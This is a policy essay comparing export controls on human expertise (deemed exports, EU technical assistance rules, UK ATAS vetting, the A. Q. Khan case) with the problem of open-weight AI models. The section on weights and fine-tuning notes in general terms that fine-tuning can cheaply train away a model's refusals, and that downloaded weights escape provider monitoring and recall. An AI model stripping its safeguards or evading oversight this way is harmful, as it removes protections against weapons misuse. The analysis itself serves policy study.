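# Controls on Dangerous Expertise, from People to Open-Weight AI Models

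## Why states regulate expertise, and what an open-weight model is

Controls on dangerous expertise are the laws and vetting procedures states use to limit who may learn, teach or take abroad the know-how behind weapons and the equipment that makes them. They apply to people, including engineers, students, visiting scientists and laboratory staff, and exist alongside the better-known controls on goods, such as export licences for machine tools.

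The same worry now applies to AI models. In 2025, several AI companies put extra safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help) on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Some capable models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the file that makes up the model, run it on a private machine and retrain it. Controls designed for people may not work on a file.

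### Know-how without goods

Suppose an engineer has spent ten years at an American company that makes high-grade carbon fibre, a light, strong material used in aircraft and also in missiles and uranium centrifuges. The engineer resigns and moves abroad to join a manufacturer whose fibre keeps coming out brittle. The engineer carries no drawings or files, so customs officers could search every bag and find nothing to stop. Within a year the new employer's fibre is good enough, because the engineer can tell from the look of a bad batch which oven ran too hot.

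States regulate know-how apart from goods because of cases like this. American rules once described the engineer's situation almost exactly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States as a "release", the legal term for an act that reveals controlled know-how. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, the current text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, instead names inspection and oral or written exchanges. Under that wording, the engineer makes a release by explaining the oven to the new colleagues, but no longer just by drawing on memory.

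Hiring experts may not be enough to master a technology. Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, a King's College London study, divides what a producer needs into equipment, materials and information, which usually have to be combined through many rounds of trial and improvement. Stewart's test case is carbon fibre. China made domestic production a priority in its 2011 five-year plan, and Chinese firms legally bought equipment overseas, took over foreign companies and hired outside experts. They still could make only the most common industrial grades in more than batch quantities. Industry specialists told Stewart that the obstacle was combining the pieces, and that there was no shortcut. The finding is ten years old and concerns commercial production, whereas a weapons programme might need only a batch.

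Part of the difficulty is that the information comes in two forms. Written knowledge, which Stewart calls "explicit", is anything that can be recorded in a document or file, such as a formula, a blueprint or a temperature schedule. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from a practitioner and find hard to write down, such as an engineer's ability to recognize a bad batch. Written knowledge can be copied perfectly and sent in seconds, while tacit knowledge spreads slowly, mostly through training, joint work and job changes. Stewart's case studies suggest that documents alone do not give a producer the capability.

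The clearest illustration among those cases is the Iraqi scientist nicknamed "Dr Germ", who studied in the United Kingdom and then went home to work on Iraq's biological weapons programme. Stewart does not treat the case as an export-control matter, because the scientist left the UK with only an education.

### What export law means by "technology"

In export law, "technology" means information rather than devices. *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's technology-security office, gives the definition used in the US Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods with both civil and military uses. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to install, maintain, repair or refurbish it. The information can take any form, including a drawing or a conversation.

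"Development" and "production" are both broad terms. *Export Controlled Technology*, staff guidance from SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, defines development as every stage before serial production, including design research, and production as every stage from product engineering through assembly to testing and quality assurance. The word "necessary" limits what is covered. A lecture on polymer chemistry may help a carbon-fibre maker, but it isn't necessary for making a controlled grade of fibre.

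Supplier states agree their control lists through international regimes that use a similar formula, and the European Union's list adds examples such as blueprints, formulae, manuals and source code. Stewart reads these texts as aimed mainly at written knowledge. The texts also exclude information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", a phrase that Stewart finds loosely defined and poorly understood. The American rules reach further into teaching. SLAC's *Deemed Export* tells the laboratory's staff that hands-on training in the use of controlled equipment can be a release. But the United States also excludes most published technology and software from its dual-use controls, which has large consequences for AI models that anyone can download.

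### Three families of control

Deemed-export rules apply export licensing to the release of technology to foreigners inside the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in a Texas laboratory counts as an export, even though nothing has left the country.

Intangible technology transfer controls cover know-how that crosses a border without goods, whether by email, by telephone, in a training course or with a travelling expert. Most are tied to lists of sensitive items, and some also require a licence depending on how the recipient will use the help, even if the item is not listed.

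Personnel vetting determines who may work with the most dangerous materials. In the United States, a person must pass an FBI records check before gaining access to a listed pathogen or toxin, and employers who handle the most dangerous materials continue to assess whether their staff are reliable.

### Weights, fine-tuning and the two ways to offer a model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It turns the words it receives into numbers, passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It adds one fragment to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They are close to random at the start of training. The developer's software then goes through a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that came next, and adjusts every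 weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of these comparisons, the weights and the program's architecture (the plan of its layers) together make up the working model. What the model has learned is spread across the weights, so no passage in the file holds a recipe that an inspector could find and delete.

One of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba has 235 billion weights, according to the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At one byte per weight, that makes 235 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, Bengio and colleagues estimate, but copying one costs only as much as the drive.

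Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but it needs far less data and computing power because the model already works. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university to handle a minority language. Someone else can use the same method to train away a model's refusals. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), this requires minimal cost and effort, and users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

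Who can run or modify a model depends on where its weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it questions over the internet without ever receiving the weights. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface, but the provider keeps the resulting weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most such models are not fully "open source", since their developers keep back the training data and code. That distinction matters less for control, because the weights alone are enough to use and modify the model.

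The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way round it, refuse or ban a user, and withdraw the model altogether. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists these same powers as the ones a developer loses permanently once the weights are public. (Developers usually speak of "releasing" a model. Since export law gives that word a meaning of its own, "publishing" is the safer term for putting weights online.)

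For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. Because they never sent a query to Z.ai, the company had no log of their questions, some of which concerned offensive hacking and sensitive biology, and could not refuse to answer them. The same is true when anyone else downloads and runs the model.

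No one can recall a published model. Hugging Face or a similar site can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users. But copies already on private disks or other sites remain, and a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone switch to it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for a recall. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used the models for military purposes anyway.

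This permanence is also part of the appeal of open-weight models. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient data to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw the model it relies on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

### How far open-weight models trail

The permanence of open-weight models matters more because, in late 2026, they are only about three months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as each open-weight model on a common index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo,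 was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Other measurements from 2026 give longer gaps, of four to eight months:

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability, best open-weight model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
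| AISI, July | Hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, spring | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The two estimates for spring, four months from Epoch AI and eight from CAISI, differ partly because they use different tests and partly because CAISI's figure is for a single model. It is also unsettled whether open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, the October gap for hacking is wider than the May gap for general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model six months older overall and one four months older on hacking tasks. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on hacking tasks through most of 2025, so by its own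 tests the gap has shrunk.

None of these figures measures knowledge of pathogens or nuclear materials, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities. The figures also compare only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may hold stronger ones in private. Still, they give a rough idea of how long restrictions on hosted models can delay wider access. If the pattern holds, an ability now available only through a provider's hosted model will be available for download within a year, and probably sooner. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders to prepare.

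### In what sense a model is like an expert

A consultant can adapt advice to a client in ways a textbook can't. A fermentation consultant, for example, can ask what equipment the client has, suggest a substitute for a missing reagent, and work out why a first attempt failed. A capable model is closer to the consultant, because it answers a person's specific question and adapts its advice as they report back. Anyone who has its weights can also fine-tune it for a specialty. But it is as easy to copy as a textbook. Export law has long dealt with both documents and advisers, and an open-weight model combines the properties that make each awkward to regulate.

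Beyond that, the comparison is only an analogy. A model has no hands-on laboratory experience, so any tacit knowledge it can offer comes from text, images and other recorded data. Experiments are needed to show whether that is enough to make up for a missing teacher. An expert can also refuse a client permanently or call the police. A weights file does nothing until someone runs it, and that person can first train out the refusals. Saying that a model "holds expertise" describes what its users can get from it and implies nothing about loyalty, judgement or fear of prison.

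The controls on people depend on those facts. A deemed-export licence makes sense because the person receiving the technology has a nationality. Controls on intangible transfers need a sender, a recipient and a moment when the know-how passes between them. Vetting needs an individual who has a past to check and something to lose, and who will be recognisably the same person next year. Which of these facts are untrue of a file that anyone can copy and retrain, and where they are untrue, what else could serve the same purpose?

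## How the deemed-export rule licenses knowledge by nationality

A deemed-export licence allows an employer in the United States to reveal particular know-how to a particular foreign person. The law treats the disclosure as an export to that person's country of nationality. To find out whether it needs a licence, an employer must establish what the information is, whether anyone will disclose it, who will receive it, and whether sending it to that person's country would require one.

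### From the information to the licence

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information, the content of university catalogue courses, and the results of fundamental research, which is roughly science that the researchers intend to publish. Information that remains "subject to" the regulations might still not need a licence. The employer must check the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items and technology in technical terms and gives the reasons for controlling them. Those reasons determine which countries a licence is required for.

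The deemed-export rule covers software source code "but not object code", in BIS's wording. Source code is the text that programmers write and can read, while object code is the translated version that a computer runs. The distinction probably exists because a person who runs a simulation program sees only its results, whereas a person who reads its source code can learn how the programmers solved the problem. A laboratory can therefore let a foreign employee run a controlled program in object form without a deemed-export licence, although sending the same program abroad may still require an export licence.

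Know-how for running controlled equipment has caused more trouble. The regulations defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Some senior licensing officials took the "and" to mean that an employer released "use" technology only by passing on all six kinds of knowledge. In *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General objected that one person would rarely do all six jobs. Senior BIS officials agreed to read the phrase as "and/or". But GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Export Controls* (2011) that BIS had never changed the definition and that its later clarifications might not have ended the confusion. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before it told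 the institutes that they no longer needed to apply.

Giving foreign staff potential access to controlled technology doesn't count as a release, so it isn't an export. Under BIS's definition, an inspection is a release only if it "reveals" the technology. A foreign engineer who walks past a closed machine every day has received nothing, and neither has one who has the password to a folder of drawings but never opens it. Using the password to show the drawings to a foreign person requires the same authorisation as an export. An employer would want access records, since without them it may struggle to prove that nobody opened the folder.

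The employer then has to determine the recipient's nationality under the rule. Naturalised US citizens and US permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For anyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. The inspector general criticised this in 2004 because people from countries of concern could gain access to controlled technology without scrutiny once they had acquired a second nationality, and recommended requiring a licence whenever the person's country of birth would have required one. BIS's current text still uses the most recent status.

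If an export to that country would need a licence, so does the release. But BIS has not always treated a country's nationals as it treats the country. In fiscal years 2000 to 2003 it approved 78 of 107 deemed-export applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals, despite a general policy of denying exports to both countries. BIS relied on a 1997 legal opinion that the laws against exporting to Iran and Iraq did not apply to their nationals. The inspector general answered that the opinion had not specifically addressed deemed exports. The approvals suggest that officials were in practice judging individuals, some of whom may not have intended to return.

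Commerce attached security conditions to almost all deemed-export licences, which were generally valid for two years, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The 2004 inspection quotes two typical conditions. One barred any exposure to Defense Department contracts, and the other required the employer to monitor the employee's use of powerful computers to ensure it was job-related.

### One hire, from job offer to control plan

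Suppose a private laboratory in Ohio designs five-axis machine tools, which cut metal into complicated shapes with great precision. Civilian industry depends on them, but they can also make missile parts and uranium centrifuges. The laboratory wants to hire an engineer, a Chinese citizen with a US work visa, to redesign a spindle.

The laboratory has never published its design drawings, and they are not the product of fundamental research. They contain information necessary to develop a controlled machine, so they are controlled technology. The job consists largely of reading and discussing them, so the engineer's first week of real work would involve a release. Assume the laboratory checks the control list and finds that it would need a licence to send the drawings to China. It would not need one to show them to the engineer if the engineer had recently become a permanent resident of Canada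 and the drawings could go to Canada freely. If the engineer had a US green card, the rule would not apply.

So the laboratory applies for a licence, describing the engineer, the technology and the work. Commerce consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days for all export licences in calendar 2025. While the application is pending, the engineer can do only work that reveals no technology that requires a licence.

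The licence covers the spindle drawings but excludes the machine's control software and the laboratory's military contracts. The laboratory now has to write those limits into a technology control plan, which sets out who may reach controlled technology and how the laboratory limits and records access. GAO, citing the Commerce inspector general, says a compliance inspection should look for safeguards at every point of access and a working plan that keeps foreign nationals away from technology they have no licence to see. In this laboratory, the points of access might include the shared drive, the workshop, the printer and the weekly design meeting. The plan could put the spindle files in a separate folder with an access log, and move discussion of the control software to a meeting that the engineer does not attend. The engineer's colleagues also need a briefing, because even answering a question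 over lunch could be an unlicensed release and expose the laboratory to a fine.

After two years the laboratory must renew the licence or close the folder. It cannot take back what the engineer has already learned.

Laboratory officials do not always realize that they hold controlled know-how. In 2004 the inspector general's staff found a controlled five-axis machine tool at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory in Maryland. About 45 foreign guest researchers worked in that part of NIST at a time, and it was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its operating manual. NIST officials considered most of their research fundamental and therefore exempt. They were unaware that, in BIS's view, the rule still covered know-how for using controlled equipment even when the research was exempt.

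### Arms and nuclear technology

Other departments control weapons and nuclear technology, and the arms rules treat nationality more strictly. Under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, revealing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* presents this test alongside the Commerce one. Releasing weapons data to the Ohio engineer would still count as an export to China even if the engineer had first moved to Canada. The Energy Department separately regulates technology used to produce special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium, including enriched uranium). Where State or Energy has exclusive control, the Commerce rules do not apply.

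### What the licensing figures show

Commerce has rejected very few deemed-export applications. In fiscal 2001 it approved 822 and rejected three. This may partly reflect which applications firms choose to submit. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that firms seldom apply for an export licence unless they expect to get it, because the process is slow and expensive. CSET's figures cover exports to China and leave out deemed exports, but the reasoning should carry over, since an employer who expects a refusal can hire someone else or give the engineer different work.

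Counting only denials can also mislead, because BIS now returns far more applications without a decision than it denies. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications of all kinds, approving 85 percent, returning 13 percent and denying 2 percent. Applications involving China are less likely to be approved. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of licensing, said the government reviewed 5,064 of them in 2022, including deemed exports, and denied or returned about 26 percent, as Sumaira FH (2023) reported in *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*.

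Deemed exports made up about 846 of the 12,446 licence applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2003, or 7 percent. BIS's statistics page lists a separate deemed-export series only to 2022. The more recent totals, including the roughly 30,500 applications of 2025, cover all types of licence, so they do not show whether the share has changed.

It is harder to estimate how many releases needed a licence but did not have one. GAO compared visas with licences for fiscal years 2004 to 2009. The United States approved about 1.05 million visas for skilled workers in high-technology fields from 13 countries of concern. Over the same period, Commerce issued deemed-export licences covering 3,178 people from those countries, or about one person for every 330 visas. Many skilled jobs involve no controlled technology, and GAO notes that not every such worker needs a licence, so the gap does not measure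 violations. It shows only that if even a modest share of visa holders lacked a licence they needed, they would outnumber the people who were licensed.

GAO recommended that Commerce examine a sample of the visas to work out how many of the employers should have applied. Commerce never did so, and GAO's follow-up record lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. Commerce did improve its outreach to employers and began using immigration data in its screening, but GAO objected that, without assessing the risk, it might be contacting the wrong employers and checking the wrong records.

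In fiscal 2001, Commerce screened 54,000 visa applications from overseas to look for unlicensed releases. In fiscal 2009 it screened 150, after it switched from checking applications in bulk to following up leads and intelligence. Bulk screening had produced only 160 cases for enforcement staff to pursue, about one for every 340 applications, and GAO found that Commerce could not readily tell what had become of those cases. The screening also missed thousands of people already in the United States who were changing to a work visa.

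Checks on licence holders have been patchy as well. In 2002 Commerce officials told GAO that their staff did not regularly visit firms to check compliance with licence conditions, partly because some conditions were inherently hard to enforce. BIS set up a monitoring programme in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing competing priorities and its budget. For years, an employer could obtain one licence after another without the government checking whether it had kept to the terms of the first. According to GAO's follow-up record, Commerce later took action to monitor compliance.

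### The exclusion for advanced chips

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and of the equipment and know-how for making them. After deliberations with the National Security Council, and with clearance from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, BIS left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement. An American chip company could therefore show the newly controlled technology and source code to a Chinese employee in the United States without a licence under that requirement, although the deemed-export rule would normally have required one. The company still needed permission to send the same files to China.

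*BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, describes the agencies' reasoning. The agencies accepted that some Chinese nationals might unlawfully pass technology to China. But they judged that access to foreign talent helped national security more than this risk harmed it, and that licensing could damage American companies' innovation and technological lead. The chip controls were meant to slow China's progress, and driving out engineers who kept the American industry ahead would have partly defeated that purpose. BIS officials added that companies have good reasons to guard their secrets, since a leak could threaten the business and lead to prosecution or administrative penalties.

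The inspector general did not dispute the decision to exclude deemed exports. In an alert of 4 October 2023, the office argued that the exclusion left a risk BIS had no plan to address, and asked BIS to consider writing one. Later that month BIS invited public comments on the exclusion. Most comments supported it, warning that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and upset project planning. BIS kept the exclusion and told the inspector general that, given the policy reasons and the supportive comments, it did not intend to write a plan at that time. The inspector general replied in the 2024 audit that BIS had asked the public about the exclusion but not about a plan to reduce the risk.

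By then the disagreement had narrowed to whether companies' own precautions work. BIS said that companies restrict access to sensitive technology, vet their employees and have them sign non-disclosure agreements, and that its workshops and seminars teach companies how to comply. But senior BIS officials told the auditors that the bureau had no programme to assess whether these internal controls worked. The inspector general concluded that BIS could not be certain the controls were reducing the risk, and that companies might grow careless if nobody checked. In August 2024 BIS agreed with the recommendation to take "proactive actions" and promised more outreach, which can tell companies what the law requires but gives BIS little evidence of whether they comply.

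The inspector general has the better argument on this narrower point. No engineer would lose a job because BIS inspected a company's access logs, so the benefits of foreign talent are no reason to leave the logs unexamined. A company's interest in secrecy also doesn't fully match the government's, because some information may have little commercial value but great value to a foreign military. In BIS's favour, inspections need staff and money, and BIS had already run short of both for its earlier monitoring of licence holders. The inspector general's case is also based on risk, and the audit reports no leak traced to the exclusion.

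The auditors also drew a statistical sample of 76 from the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS had approved over five years, and found that all 76 approvals complied with the regulations. The government had good evidence about the transactions that licensing officers reviewed, but very little about the releases it had exempted.

A later BIS rule on advanced chip designs and metal 3D printing also contained exclusions for deemed exports, to avoid disruption, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS revised the chip controls again on 19 November 2026 to reach data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. None of the four main changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concerns deemed exports.

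## How intangible transfer controls follow know-how across borders

Few countries have copied the American deemed-export rule, which Stewart attributes partly to the paperwork. In Europe, a licence is usually required only when know-how crosses a border or when someone helps a weapons programme. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It applies directly in every member state, but national authorities grant the licences.

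### Emails, phone calls and visits

Anyone who sends listed software or technology out of the EU by email, telephone or other electronic means is exporting it and needs an authorisation. The list has more than 1,800 entries, according to the European Commission's report on the *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Whoever decides to make the transfer, whether a company or a single researcher, must get the authorisation, even if the recipient's purpose is harmless.

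"Making available" listed technology electronically to someone outside the EU also counts as an export. Under that wording, a company that puts controlled drawings on a server and gives a Brazilian subsidiary the password has probably exported them, even if nobody in Brazil opens the folder. The American rule on foreign staff is looser because potential access alone does not count as a release.

The regulation treats help from a person separately, as technical assistance. It defines this as technical support with work such as repair, development, manufacture or testing, including training and passing on "working knowledge or skills". The rules cover help given from the EU into another country, and help that an EU resident gives abroad or to a foreign resident on a temporary visit. But the helper needs a licence only if the help relates to a listed item and the authorities have warned that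 the item may be meant for a weapons programme or certain military uses. A helper who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

Oddly, the rules can treat the same know-how differently depending on how it is shared. Suppose a Belgian firm makes a listed grade of carbon fibre. If one of its engineers emails the oven-temperature schedule to a customer in India, the firm needs a licence. It also needs one if the engineer reads the schedule aloud over the telephone, because the definition of an export includes describing technology over "a voice transmission medium". But if the engineer flies to India and spends a month teaching the operators at the oven, that is technical assistance, which requires no licence unless someone knows of a weapons use or has warned of one.

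Stewart's research suggests that the month at the oven would help the customer far more than the schedule would. Legislators may have wanted to spare companies a licence application for every service visit, but the control is weakest for the know-how that is hardest to get any other way.

An engineer who leaves the EU permanently may escape the regulation, because its assistance rules cover only people who live in the EU or give help from there. Some national laws also cover people abroad. British controls apply to a UK person abroad who transfers software or technology for use in weapons of mass destruction, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Stewart adds that UK law forbids helping another country to acquire uranium enrichment, even when the help is given from outside the UK.

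Customs officers see none of these transfers. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann writes that enforcement has to rely on investigation, including audits that use digital forensics. British inspectors visit companies that transfer technology electronically under licence, and exporters sometimes report themselves. The UK received 267 voluntary disclosures about exports of all kinds in 2025. An email usually leaves a copy on a server, but a month of teaching may leave only a plane ticket and an invoice. To detect a breach through teaching, the authorities probably depend on a colleague's report or on intelligence from the receiving country.

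European governments are still working out how to apply these rules. The European Commission lists intangible transfers and technical assistance among the implementation problems that national experts discussed in 2024. Member states reported 270 infringements that year, up from 192 in 2023, but the total covers dual-use exports in general and does not show how many involved know-how.

### When the purpose triggers the licence

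End-use controls apply to unlisted items. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles to deliver them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authorities. Member states can also require a licence when the exporter only suspects such a use, and the UK has done the same for weapons of mass destruction. In the United States, the Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

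The power to warn an exporter is useful because a government may have intelligence the exporter lacks. British officials used end-use controls 77 times in 2025 to stop unlisted items from leaving the country. Intervening in time is harder when the item is an email. Stewart considers assistance controls a helpful deterrent and fallback, though governments tend not to use them often.

The EU rules also cover documents more broadly than teaching. The end-use control covers unlisted technology, but the assistance control covers only listed items unless a member state has extended it. Without that extension, the regulation requires no licence to train a foreign weapons programme's staff in person on an unlisted machine, although sanctions or criminal law might still forbid it.

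Section 744.6 of the US Export Administration Regulations restricts what people do, even when no American goods or technology are involved. It requires "US persons" to obtain a licence before they support certain foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Support includes any job or service that the person knows may assist such a programme. The individual therefore has to judge whether a job needs a licence, and an employment contract or public staff page could later reveal a mistake.

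In October 2022, BIS extended this rule to cover work on advanced chip production in China. An American engineer at a Chinese chip plant could now need a licence to keep doing the same job. The same package of controls left out deemed exports. Both choices are consistent with an aim of keeping skilled people working for the American chip industry.

### Vetting students before they arrive

The UK vets foreign postgraduate students and researchers in sensitive subjects through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). They must obtain a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa or begin research. Nationals of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and seven other countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt.

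The subject and the applicant's nationality trigger the check, so officials do not have to identify a particular piece of controlled technology. Applying is free and done online. According to Stewart, the scheme is designed to find people who already have links to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The university must see the certificate before it enrols a student, and can lose its right to sponsor visas if it fails to check. An audit of enrolment records could reveal a breach.

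The UK government's report gives the 2025 decisions:

| Applicants | Approved | Refused | Share of decisions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

These rates are far higher than those for American deemed-export licences, probably because an employer who expects a refusal can choose not to apply, while a student who wants the place must apply.

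Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 13th January 2026*, 2026). A letter from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office gives the 2017 figure as 19,300, in which case applications would have somewhat less than doubled.

Officials aim to decide ATAS applications within 30 working days. They missed that target for 670 of the 33,945 applications received by mid-November 2025, or about 2 percent, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). In the January debate, Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, said some of the university's applicants had waited up to six months and a tenth of its ATAS students had their start dates affected. She said that other universities had lost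 researchers to rival countries, and that when her office rang the Foreign Office about a Syrian academic's case, helpline staff did not know what ATAS was.

Both accounts could be accurate. Even if only a small share of decisions nationwide are late, the delays can do a lot of damage if they affect research projects with fixed start dates. A decision made on time can also arrive after term has started.

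Outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme refuses the right people. In an exchange on Parallel Parliament, the government told an MP who asked about Chinese applicants that it does not publish decisions by country. In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled that officials could cite national security to withhold a breakdown of refusals. A check for existing links also cannot identify a student who joins a weapons programme only after graduating.

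### What A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan

The standard example of know-how leaving with a person is Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. He studied in Berlin, Delft and Leuven, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was helping to develop centrifuges for Urenco, the Dutch, British and German uranium-enrichment consortium. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. Khan left the Netherlands suddenly in 1975 and was working for a Pakistani laboratory by 1976. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a Dutch history of the enrichment plant, recounts that he confessed in 2004 to having sold nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

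The documents are the best-known part of the Khan story. According to a press release about a radio investigation, archived by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a secret Dutch government report concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. That included access to the 4-M, a newer centrifuge then under development. For years, though, the usual account was that he had stolen outdated designs. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel notes that the public version of the report, which went to parliament in 1980, did not mention the 4-M. The secret report is strong evidence of what Khan could have copied, but weaker evidence of which papers left the country.

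Khan's contacts supplied equipment. Early in 1977 Khan met the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos and asked him for goods for an enrichment laboratory. Slebos later told a court that he had regularly supplied the project since then, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*. After export officials warned Slebos not to send an oscilloscope without a licence, he shipped its main unit towards Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, mentions another export from the Netherlands, of 6,500 specially hard tubes. Khan also wrote to former colleagues, and his letters are among the government papers released under Dutch freedom-of-information law and collected in Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*. Some former teachers and colleagues helped Khan deliberately and others unwittingly, according to Boer, vd Keur and colleagues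 (2004) in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*.

The third thing Khan took was his experience as a trained metallurgist who had spent about three years among people developing centrifuges, including time at Urenco's plant in Almelo. This is the hardest part to measure because no inventory of it exists. It probably helped him interpret the designs, choose the right parts and know whom to ask for them.

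Today's EU regulation would have required a licence for listed equipment, and it would have covered a Dutch colleague who knowingly answered Khan's letters with advice on enrichment. But its assistance rules would probably not have applied to what Khan learned at FDO. They cover help given inside the EU only when the recipient lives outside the EU and is visiting temporarily, and Khan lived and worked in the Netherlands. They also would not have covered Khan's own work in Pakistan. An American laboratory would have needed to consider a deemed-export licence, so someone would at least have had to decide how much of the technology Khan should see.

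### How close the help is to a working product

Help with basic research is less useful to a weapons programme than help with a nearly finished device. Stewart's model of how producers acquire a capability accounts for this by using NASA's nine-point scale of technology readiness. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 9, the system has worked in actual operation. Stewart treats know-how at levels 6 to 9 as directly relevant to weapons, at levels 4 and 5 as indirectly relevant, and at levels 1 to 3 as basic.

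Stewart applied the scale, tentatively, to several real collaborations:

| Case | Readiness level | On a control list? |
|---|---|---|
| UK universities' projects with Indian nuclear bodies | 1–2 | No |
| UK universities' research with Chinese aerospace bodies | 1–4 | No |
| Nuclear fuel evaluation in Norway for the Brazilian navy | 7 | No |
| US academic's sharing of controlled information with a Chinese student | Not rated | Yes |

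The Brazilian case is the most troubling for a system based on lists, because the work was close to practical use but was on no list. Stewart also found in 2016 that the lists left out nuclear weapon designs. Adding them would give a government legal grounds to act if someone sent a leaked design abroad.

Stewart also looked at 3D printing, where even with a digital file, operators had to adjust the settings for the alloy, the surroundings and the quirks of each machine.

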